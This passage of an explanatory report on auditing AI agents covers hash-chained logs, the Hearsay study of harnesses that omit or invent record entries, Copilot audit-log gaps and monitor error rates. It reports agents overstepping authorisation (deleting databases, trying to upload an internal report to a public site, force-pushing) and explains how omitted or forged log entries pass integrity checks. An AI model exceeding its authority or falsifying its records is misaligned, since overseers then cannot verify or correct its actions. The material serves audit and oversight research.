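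(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 7 = 4/7 ≈ 57.1%

This number is less informative than the verdicts behind it. DEMM gives full marks for the model's reasoning because it replaces that reasoning with an "authorisation envelope", meaning the inputs the agent had, the constraints on it and the actions open to it. But Solozobov finds that the public records of all three incidents lack this envelope, so the score includes full credit for a missing substitute. Without that credit, the score would be 3/7, or about 43%.

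Merging the first two properties also means that the merged property counts as fully fillable in all three incidents, although only half of it is well established. The accounts identify the agent that acted, but Solozobov says they leave open who authorised the destruction.

The cases also received identical scores despite large differences in the evidence. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, Grigorev cites AWS's findings, and the Cursor case rests on one anonymous post. Solozobov ranks the sources by strength in the text, but the ranking does not affect the score. Solozobov also rates the policy basis as unfillable in every case. This seems too harsh for Replit, because accounts of the freeze survive and only its exact wording is in doubt.

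DEMM rates an organisation's evidence on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, staff assemble evidence by hand when someone challenges a decision, and at the highest, the organisation continuously monitors whether its evidence is sufficient. Each property gets its own level. DEMM avoids a misleading average by setting the overall level to the lowest among the properties that the auditor's questions require, so excellent records of who acted cannot make up for having no record of the rule. Solozobov has not yet calibrated the thresholds between levels.

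### The 140 synthetic scenarios

Solozobov also ran the software on 140 artificial scenarios, 20 for each of seven designs. Six involve AI agents, and the seventh is a conventional system that follows explicit rules. "Within one system" means that the whole run stays on a platform that keeps structured records, while "across systems" means that it also passes through outside tools or services. The average completeness scores were:

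| Design | Within one system | Across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Conventional system, no agent | 100% | not tested |

The pattern is plausible, because human approvals help to identify who was responsible, delegation between agents makes this harder, and records get lost where one system hands over to another. The exercise cannot confirm the pattern, however, because Solozobov wrote the theory that predicts it, the generator that produces the scenarios, and the rules that downgrade evidence according to the type of design. The paper calls this its most serious threat to validity and presents the figures as a demonstration that the method runs. They are not estimates of how complete real organisations' records are.

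Before the software can assess a decision, it has to find where that decision begins and ends in the record. It did this poorly when several agents worked within one system, treating almost every tool call as a new decision. Its F1 score, which combines missed boundaries with false ones and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.13. Solozobov acknowledges that poorly chosen thresholds may partly explain the low score. An auditor who asks whether "the decision" followed policy may also have trouble telling where it begins and ends when several agents each contributed a step.

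### How often does a check for a log overclaim?

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion paper, tests for the container fallacy with 64 synthetic cases, made by putting eight kinds of evidence through eight conditions. In the first condition, the evidence is complete. Five others each remove the delegation records, the policy, the context (such as the model version), some of the links between records, or everything except the final action. Another introduces conflicting identities, and the last keeps documents written afterwards but removes the records made at the time. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence to answer the question asked about them.

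A checking method "overclaims" when it classifies the evidence as sufficient even though a required property is missing, incomplete or in conflict. The overclaim rate is the share of all 64 cases in which this happens.

| Method | Cases declared sufficient | Wrongly declared sufficient | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a record in a valid format? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
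| Is there a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Are all four standard types of document present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the evidence pass the validator for its own type? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's property-by-property scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The 75% figure follows almost directly from the test's design. The check for a trace passes seven of the eight conditions, because only the last one leaves no trace. Only one of those seven has complete evidence, so the check is wrong in six conditions out of eight. If seven out of every eight cases had complete evidence, the same check could overclaim in at most 12.5% of them. The test therefore shows that a trace can survive when the policy or the approval is missing, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

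The bottom half of the table does not fit the theory well. A checklist of documents is still a check for containers, yet neither it nor the validators ever produced an overclaim. The checklist could not fail in these 64 cases because the four types of document appear together only when the evidence is complete. By Solozobov's description, it could fail elsewhere if an organisation had all four but lacked the policy or the chain of authority behind a particular decision, but the benchmark contains no such case.

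Unlike the simpler methods, Solozobov's scorer is meant to identify which properties are missing. It classified 288 of 512 properties correctly (56.25%), which is not far above guessing between "sufficient" and "insufficient". On the action boundary (what someone requested or allowed, and what actually ran), it was right in only 16 of 64 cases. An auditor relying on it would learn that the evidence was inadequate but would often look for the wrong record.

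Solozobov wrote the rules that determine the benchmark's correct answers. Two mechanical passes of those rules gave identical answers, which confirms that the rules run consistently but not that human auditors would agree with them. Solozobov calls for independent scorers and records from real deployments, and accepts that the paper's central claim should weaken if simple checks rarely overclaim on broader evidence.

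## Why can a log that passes its integrity check still hide a violation?

An integrity check compares a log with an earlier state of the same log, so it cannot reveal a difference between the log and what the agent did. A log can therefore pass the check when the violation is missing from it. Solozobov's benchmark also included signed and hash-chained records that were not enough to answer the question asked about them.

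### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. With a good function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization service for AI agents, uses a typical recipe for chaining log entries together. Write eᵢ for the content of entry i, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end. The fingerprint of entry i is then:

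hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

The starting value h₀ is fixed. Each entry stores its own fingerprint and the previous entry's. To verify the log, a program recomputes every fingerprint from the start and reports the first mismatch. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that a draft format for agent audit logs, submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, also chains entries with SHA-256.

Suppose the shop's refund agent logs four refunds. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

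| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $40 | 0000 | 8f3a |
| 2 | Refund of $250 | 8f3a | 51c7 |
| 3 | Refund of $90 | 51c7 | d20e |
| 4 | Refund of $700 | d20e | 6b94 |

Someone later changes the $250 to $95, which puts the refund below the approval threshold. Entry 2 now hashes to a61d, which does not match the stored 51c7. If the forger also replaces the stored value, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the edit, the forger must recompute the hashes for entries 2, 3 and 4, which is quick for anyone who can rewrite the whole log. The chain is then valid but ends in a different hash, such as 3ef8. An auditor can tell that something changed only if someone kept a copy of the original final hash, 6b94, where the forger could not reach it. Such a copy, usually stored with the number of entries, is called a checkpoint.

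A secret key also offers some protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that can chain log entries under a key, so a forger who can write to the log but lacks the key cannot produce valid fingerprints. But an agent's harness often writes the log, and if it also signs the log, the system under audit holds the key and could forge valid entries.

### Losing the newest entries

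Someone can delete the newest entries in a log without breaking the chain, although deleting older ones would break it. If someone removes entry 4, the $700 refund, the first three entries still verify because none of them depends on it. *BioFirewall* states the general rule that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without a checkpoint, a verifier can't distinguish a log whose last entries were deleted from one that never had them.

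In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) tested this on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints held elsewhere after entries 200 and 400. Zhou cut one copy to 550 entries and another to 350, and both passed the log's own check. The checkpoint at 400 exposed the cut to 350, because 350 entries cannot reproduce a fingerprint that depends on 400. It could not expose the cut to 550, which removed only entries added after that checkpoint. Until the next checkpoint, anyone who controlled the log could have removed up to 200 entries unnoticed.

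An organisation therefore has to choose how often to make checkpoints based on how much recent history it is willing to lose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests making one after every privileged action in high-risk deployments and one at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. Someone also has to send the checkpoints to another party. Zhou's tool prepares them but does not publish them on a schedule, so an organisation that installed it and did nothing else would have no outside copy.

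### Events that nobody recorded

Now suppose the harness never logged the $700 refund. The log has three entries and ends in d20e, just as it would if someone had deleted entry 4. A checkpoint made after the refund would reveal a deletion, because it would show four entries ending in 6b94. But if the refund was never logged, the checkpoint would match the log, with three entries ending in d20e, and so would not reveal the omission.

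An event can go unrecorded for ordinary reasons. A developer may not have thought to log it, the database may have crashed before saving it, or the agent may have acted through a route that bypasses the log. None of these breaks a link between entries, because the missing event never had an entry.

Financial auditors test separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Zhao borrows this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, which calls the first occurrence and the second completeness. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries in the books and looks for outside evidence of them. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an outside source and checks that the books contain what it shows.

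In Zhao's teaching case, the document agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes its integrity check. It records three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent bypassed its log, the log lost the entry, or someone else used the account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but Zhao still calls that email's compliance undecidable because the policy covers only emails the agent sent. If the gateway had recorded which program sent the email, an auditor might have been able to settle the question.

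### Why the agent's own log cannot support a claim about every action

Zhao proves that this limit holds for any method of reading the log. The proof treats the agent and the team that runs it as one "audited party", and makes these assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
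- When an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- If a record is complete for a period, no event of the kind it covers is missing from it.

A "world" is any possible history of the period, together with the records it would have left, that is consistent with these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it uses only the records, returns *supported* only when the claim is true, and returns *contradicted* only when the claim is false.

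**Lemma 1.** If two worlds produce the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule that uses only those records returns *undecidable* in both.

The rule must give the same verdict in both worlds because the log is its only evidence, so either *supported* or *contradicted* would be wrong in one of them. For the shop, the claim might be that a manager approved every refund above $100. In one world, the agent paid only the three refunds in its log, and a manager approved the $250 one. In the other, the agent also paid a $700 refund without approval and did not log it. The log and its fingerprints are identical in both worlds.

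**Corollary 1.** If, in every world, a further violating action could occur without changing the independent records that the rule uses, then a sound rule never returns *supported*.

To see why, suppose the rule returned *supported* in some world. If the claim is false there, the verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, there is another possible world with the same records in which the audited party also took a violating action and left it out of its log. The claim is false in that second world, so by Lemma 1 the rule should have returned *undecidable*. An auditor who reads only the agent's log can never rule out such an omission, and sampling more entries does not help, because an unrecorded action cannot appear in any sample.

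**Corollary 3.** Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints of the audited party's entries cannot justify *supported*.

The unlogged refund changes none of the entries, so it changes none of their signatures or checkpoints. All of them still verify.

These results apply to claims about all of an agent's actions. An auditor with independent approval records could still find that the three logged refunds complied. The standard of proof is also strict, since a sound rule has to be right in every possible world. A professional auditor might accept the log after judging that omissions are unlikely. Zhao does not cover the sampling and materiality judgements that a professional audit involves. The proof does show that the auditor's confidence would have to rest on something outside the log, such as tests of the logging software or a second record.

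### Why one exception can refute the same claim

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming one. Zhao's Proposition 1 concerns a policy that requires a grant for every action of a certain kind. If the records include such an action and a complete grant log contains no grant covering it, *contradicted* is the correct verdict in every world with those records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, and no grant covered it, because a complete log would contain that grant.

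The email of 6 March meets these conditions if the authorization server's log is complete. The gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's log shows the agent sent it, and the server has no grant for it. The claim that every email in March followed P-7 is then false, no matter how many other records are missing. Without that email, the auditor would have to match every March delivery at the gateway to a grant before calling the claim supported.

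A refutation requires only one violating action, so the auditor can tolerate gaps in the log of actions. But the log of grants must have no relevant gaps, for the same reason that the ticketing system must have none in the refund example.

### A harness that writes false entries

The proof shows that a sealed log could hide an omission. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with real software and looked at what agent frameworks record today. They examined the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three have an append-only log written by the framework itself, and one of those adds a checksum that it computes over its own log. The other thirteen have no such log.

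A language model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each. A model from another company made the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other, where the first model gave none. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other judgements and agreed on 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80% minimum. The sample did not include the judgement about outside checking, so people have not confirmed it directly. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

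Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider write a false record. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain correctly verified on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

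The invented statements break Zhao's assumption that the audited party never records something that did not happen. Corollaries 1 and 3 still hold, because false entries only add to the possible histories the auditor must rule out. False entries are a bigger problem for Proposition 1. For the email of 6 March, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. If that log could contain false entries, the auditor would want the gateway to identify the sender. In practice, though, an audited party has little reason to invent evidence of its own violation.

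### Missing tool calls that nobody planned

Dai and colleagues also found gaps that they had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, then saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent, and 19 runs were missing at least one. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came in a group and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

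Refused calls do not run, so these gaps probably did not hide any completed action. But they can hide earlier attempts. If the agent tried something forbidden and then found another way to do it, an auditor would see only the attempt that SWE-agent accepted, with no sign in the record of an earlier one.

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is misleading.

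### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a false record looks wrong to someone who reads it closely. They used 140 runs, in which five harnesses each attempted fourteen coding tasks twice. Three language models read each record, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. The models had to name the fault the agent was working on and quote evidence for their answer. Five people each read one record per task and were also asked to name the fault.

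In a separate test, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added a single item in each copy. Twenty people read originals and altered copies in separate sessions and had to say whether each had been altered. Three people judged each copy.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the record | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
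| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | not tested |
| Quoted evidence that came from more than the agent's own words | 69% | 41% | 48% | not measured |
| The reader's own estimate of that share | 87% | 96% | 94% | not measured |
| Flagged an altered record | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Flagged a clean record | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

The records clearly helped the models explain a run, since the models could rarely name the fault without them. Telling whether a record is true is a different task. Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it flagged records more readily, whether or not they had been altered. The gap between its rates for altered and unaltered records was about 43 percentage points, the same as Claude's.

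The models also overrated their evidence. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's account of itself, but only 69% did. Gemini labelled 96% that way, but only 41% did. Even the lower figures overstate how much of the evidence was independent, because they count tool output that the harness had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, which in this test was two files supplied by the researchers. An auditor who asks a language model to review a log should not rely on the model's own report of how well supported its findings are.

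The detection rates apply to fairly careful alterations, and clumsier changes might be easier to spot. Before the test, the researchers adjusted their method until a Claude model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better than 37%.

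Omissions made while the harness was running were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, compared with 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. Claude called all 14 records with the invented claim about passing tests unfaithful. Those records had no test output to support the claim, which gave Claude a reason to be suspicious. DeepSeek called 11 of these 14 unfaithful, the same number as for the honest records, so it could not tell these apart either.

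### A second record, written outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested an independent record. Whatever a harness writes in its own log, it has to call the model and act on the computer, so the researchers logged both from outside the harness. A relay between the harness and the model saved every request and reply, and a monitor recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this record or reach the model by another route.

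A program then compared the two records in both directions. An entry found only in the independent record was an omission, and one found only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite. On the 28 falsified aider runs, where the hash chain had revealed nothing, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented statements.

Some differences are harmless because a harness legitimately writes some text itself, such as error messages. The program needs a list of exemptions for this text, and the list strongly affects the number of false alarms.

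| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, with rules developed on the same records and the originals available | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
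| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek test is weaker than its best figures suggest, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading the records. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because harnesses record the final tool output of a run but never send it back to the model, so the relay does not see it. The researchers had specified an exemption for this output in one harness and later extended it to two others.

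The GPT-5.5 test on three harnesses is the most convincing because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results. A rule that never flagged anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared each of 199 clean records from this test and the DeepSeek test with the independent record of a different task. The program flagged all 199. For one of the two later harnesses, the scoring script fixed in advance could not read the database properly, so it found only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions. The figure of 52 uses a corrected reading, which found all 8.

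The monitor on the computer matters as much as the relay, because a harness could give the same false result to the model and to its own record, and the relay would then save it too. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the harness reported failed tests as passed. The monitor had saved each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and these codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. The monitor raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately.

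Giving the language models the independent record, however, barely changed how often they named the fault. The benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically. The independent record needs to be only slightly larger than the records it checks.

### What the second record cannot see

The comparison does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing outside the harness can confirm them. It also checks the final tool output of each run only weakly, because the monitor saves the tool's exit code but not the text it printed. The harness could alter that text without creating a mismatch. One of the two alterations missed in the three-harness GPT-5.5 test was of this kind.

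A larger problem is who controls the independent record. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, who runs the whole installation, is honest, but a regulator auditing that operator cannot assume this. In Zhao's terms, the operator belongs to the audited party, so a second record that the operator could rewrite is not independent enough to support a claim about every action.

The model provider may hold copies of the model calls that the operator cannot change. For the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the independent record byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives months later could retrieve them only if the provider still had them. The copies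 show only what passed between the harness and the model. They would show that the model requested a refund, but the shop would need its payment company's records to show that the money moved.

All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, under one operator. For an agent that sends email or pays refunds, the best independent record may be one that already exists, such as a mail gateway's log or a bank statement. Even a complete record of actions would not show whether anyone had approved an email's recipient and attachment.

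### A sound record of part of the object

A log can also mislead when every entry is present and unaltered, if an entry covers less than its reader thinks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements by a company that fingerprints public web pages. The company had observed 3,413 addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those 82, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would accept. The company could sign a fingerprint of such a reading and have it witnessed, and the fingerprint would be correct, but it would cover only the beginning of the page and would stay the same if someone changed the rest.

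The same company found 298 pages whose fingerprints changed between observations, but 294 of them kept the same length in bytes. A log that recorded each page's length instead of its content would have missed those 294 changes, even if the log were sealed.

A tool can similarly lose details of an agent's actions before it seals anything. Zhou's tool converts each command into a standard form and then fingerprints it. In the version for Codex, the conversion joins a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" becomes identical to one with the two arguments "a" and "b". The two commands then get the same fingerprint, even though they can do different things. Zhou showed this with artificial inputs and did not establish that Codex sends such commands in practice.

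Zhou also found that a valid signature can cover a statement that contradicts the log. The tool issues signed receipts that each cite a log entry and repeat some of its details. In a test, Zhou signed receipts that gave a different decision, tool, reason, rule or time from the entry they cited. The verifier accepted all five because it checked the signature and the log separately, without comparing these details. It rejected them after Zhou added the comparisons.

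Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record carry a declaration of its scope, separate from any grade of the auditor's independence. The declaration covers whether the observation finished, what population it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. For the firm's agent, it might state that the log covers all emails sent through the agent's email tool from 1 to 31 March, except one hour when the server was down. An auditor would then know not to rely on the log for emails sent in that hour or by another route. If a record has no such declaration, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow conclusions only about what was directly observed.

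The declaration is useful because it separates known gaps from unknown ones, but it can be wrong. An operator who does not know that its harness drops tool calls will declare in good faith that the log is complete. Checking the declaration still requires a second source.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using an organisation's files, had this kind of unknown gap. Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot read for each user. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the security researcher Zack Korman reports finding on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes used a file without the log recording it. He discovered this by accident while trying to produce log entries to test a product.

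Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August. According to Korman, Microsoft did not assign a CVE, a public identifier for tracking security flaws, and said it had no plans to tell customers. He later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that did not name the file. The difference matters for diagnosis, but in either case an auditor who searched the log for a particular file would not find it. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran a test in which the log listed the files.

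Nobody has published figures on how often entries were incomplete. Korman argues that the log of any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August is probably wrong, but his evidence is that he found the problem by accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is not independent confirmation, because the only report it lists is Korman's article.

Suppose a hospital has to show that nobody used Copilot to read a certain patient's file in July 2025. An entry naming the file would be good evidence that someone did, but the lack of one would not show that nobody did. A hash chain over the log would have preserved the incomplete entries unchanged. The ordinary record of file access would not help either. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file, the log is meant to show a Copilot interaction, not a normal file access by the user. Unless the hospital has another source, such as saved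 copies of Copilot's answers, it cannot determine whether the claim is true for that period, even after the fix.

Korman found one gap, and Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports another. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and to their authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but logging for two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026.

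Some gaps result from configuration. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log covers the use of AI applications from other companies only if the customer has turned on a paid feature, and those entries are kept for 180 days. An organisation that never turned it on would find no such entries, even if its staff used those applications every day. To interpret an empty search result, an auditor would need to know which settings applied at the time and whether that type of event was being logged reliably.

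## Why does neither an alert nor the lack of one settle whether policy was followed?

Threat-detection tools can't reliably make up for gaps in an organisation's log, because most detectors never compare an agent's actions with the policy. An agent could have violated policy in July even if a security monitor watched it all month and raised no alert, and an alert wouldn't prove a violation either.

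### What a detector measures

A typical detector gives each event a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some scores measure resemblance to known threats. For example, the scanner in Aegis, the tool-call firewall mentioned earlier, looks for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and attempts to read password files (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). Other scores measure departure from normal behaviour. Agent-Sentry, described in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), learns a baseline of legitimate action patterns from past runs and flags departures from it.

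Suppose the firm's document agent sends the same email twice, once before anyone has approved a grant for it and once after. The first email violates P-7 and the second complies. A detector that reads only the email gives both the same score, so treating its output as a compliance verdict would be wrong for one of them. Making the detector better at recognising dangerous text would not help.

Researchers who build test sets for these tools face the same difficulty. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) labels a call malicious only if it serves the attacker's task, follows the injected instructions, and does not occur with the same arguments when the agent does the task without an attack. But some of the labelled calls have the same function as a step in the user's own task, so whether such a call is an attack depends on what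 the user asked for.

### Four combinations

An alert can be present or absent whether or not the action complied:

| | The action complied | The action was a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | A legitimate database query containing "OR" | An attempt to publish an internal report on a public site |
| **No alert** | An email covered by an approved grant | A correct answer about executive pay, given to someone not entitled to it |

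The database query comes from the tests of Aegis. Attackers sometimes add an "OR" condition to a query to make a database return records it should withhold, so Aegis has a pattern to detect it. But an agent that looks up customers in France or Belgium also needs an "OR". All six false alarms that Yuan and colleagues report were legitimate queries of this type.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at Anthropic in which the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt. The tool's default rules forbid sending internal data outside, so the alert was right. Whether the attempt was a violation depends on the wording of the rule. P-7, for example, covers only emails that leave the firm, so a blocked email would not violate it.

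In Zhao's teaching case, the compliant email was sent on 4 March, two days before the disputed one. A signed-in user approved a grant at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the mail gateway recorded delivery of the matching attachment to the named recipient. A detector would probably raise no alert, but the email complied because of the grant.

ISACA's pay question example is the hardest for an auditor because the answer may contain no malicious code or other sign of an attack. A detector without the firm's access rules also can't check whether the person asking was entitled to the answer.

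Hospital auditors had a version of this problem before AI agents existed. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2011 that commercial tools at the time, such as FairWarning, could search access logs and flag potential violations, but did not help auditors decide which were real, even where privacy law gave objective criteria. That description fits some components of today's agent tools but not others. Aegis's pattern scanner only flags suspicious text, but the next stage of the same product evaluates policies. An auditor therefore has to find out which component produced an alert.

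### Why most alerts can be false

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks and 500 harmless tool calls. It blocked every attack and flagged 6 of the harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. In use, the chance that a flagged call is a violation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all calls that are violations.

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls in a month and 10 of them violate policy. Even if Aegis catches all 10, it also flags 1.2% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,200. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is then a violation. In general, if p is the base rate, T the share of violations that the detector catches, and F the share of compliant calls that it flags, the probability that an alert is a violation is:

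P(violation | alert) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.0001, T = 1 and F = 0.012, about 0.8% of alerts would be violations. For half of them to be violations, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, which is 1/120 of the rate in the test.

The argument comes from computer intrusion detection. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Intrusions are so rare that even if a detector flags only a small percentage of harmless events, those false alarms can outnumber the intrusions.

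The 1.2% is uncertain because it rests on six calls. If the 500 calls were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%. At the low end, there would be about 440 false alarms, and about 2% of alerts would be violations.

The assumption that only 10 of the 100,000 calls were violations affects the result more. If 1,000 were violations, nearly half of the alerts would point to real violations. An organisation rarely knows its base rate, and estimating it would require someone to check a sample of calls against the policy, which is the work people hoped the alerts would replace.

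The tool caught all 48 attacks in the test, but a detector that catches only 94% of attacks would do the same about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a catch rate that low. This calculation also assumes that the 48 were a random sample of the attacks the tool will meet, whereas Yuan and colleagues selected them from documented techniques. They acknowledge that a fixed set of rules and patterns may miss new variants. The test did not measure how often the tool catches other kinds of violations, such as a refund without approval.

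An alert can make a violation likely when an auditor already has a reason to suspect one, such as a complaint from the recipient. At Aegis's measured rates, an alert multiplies the odds of a violation by about 83 (100% divided by 1.2%). For an alert picked from the whole month's calls, as in the calculation above, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and remain below 1 in 100. If the auditor already thought a violation was as likely as not, the odds would rise to 83 to 1. The alert would be strong evidence if the suspected violation were of a kind that Aegis can detect. For ISACA's pay question, where the catch rate may be close to zero, the lack of an alert would leave the odds practically unchanged.

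### Error rates on real traffic

Most published tests use attacks that researchers wrote, but Anthropic has also measured errors on its own employees' work with Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower second stage reasons about any action the filter flags.

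| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic (10,000 calls) | Dangerous actions missed, real cases (52) | Data leaks missed, synthetic cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 52 real cases were "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and the miss rate for those might be higher.

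In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors are especially relevant to an audit because they concern the agent's authority to act, which also remained unclear after Grigorev's agent destroyed his course platform.

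In a later study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The lack of an objection from a human reviewer can therefore also be weak evidence that policy was followed.

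Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A flag alone would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the agent had done such harm. The remaining sessions were not necessarily all false alarms, because some may have contained lesser harms or serious ones that the user had asked for.

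The results look much worse when instructions are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. The instructions varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. A language model, with some human checking, judged whether each of 253 actions should have gone ahead:

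| | Should have been blocked | Should have been allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |

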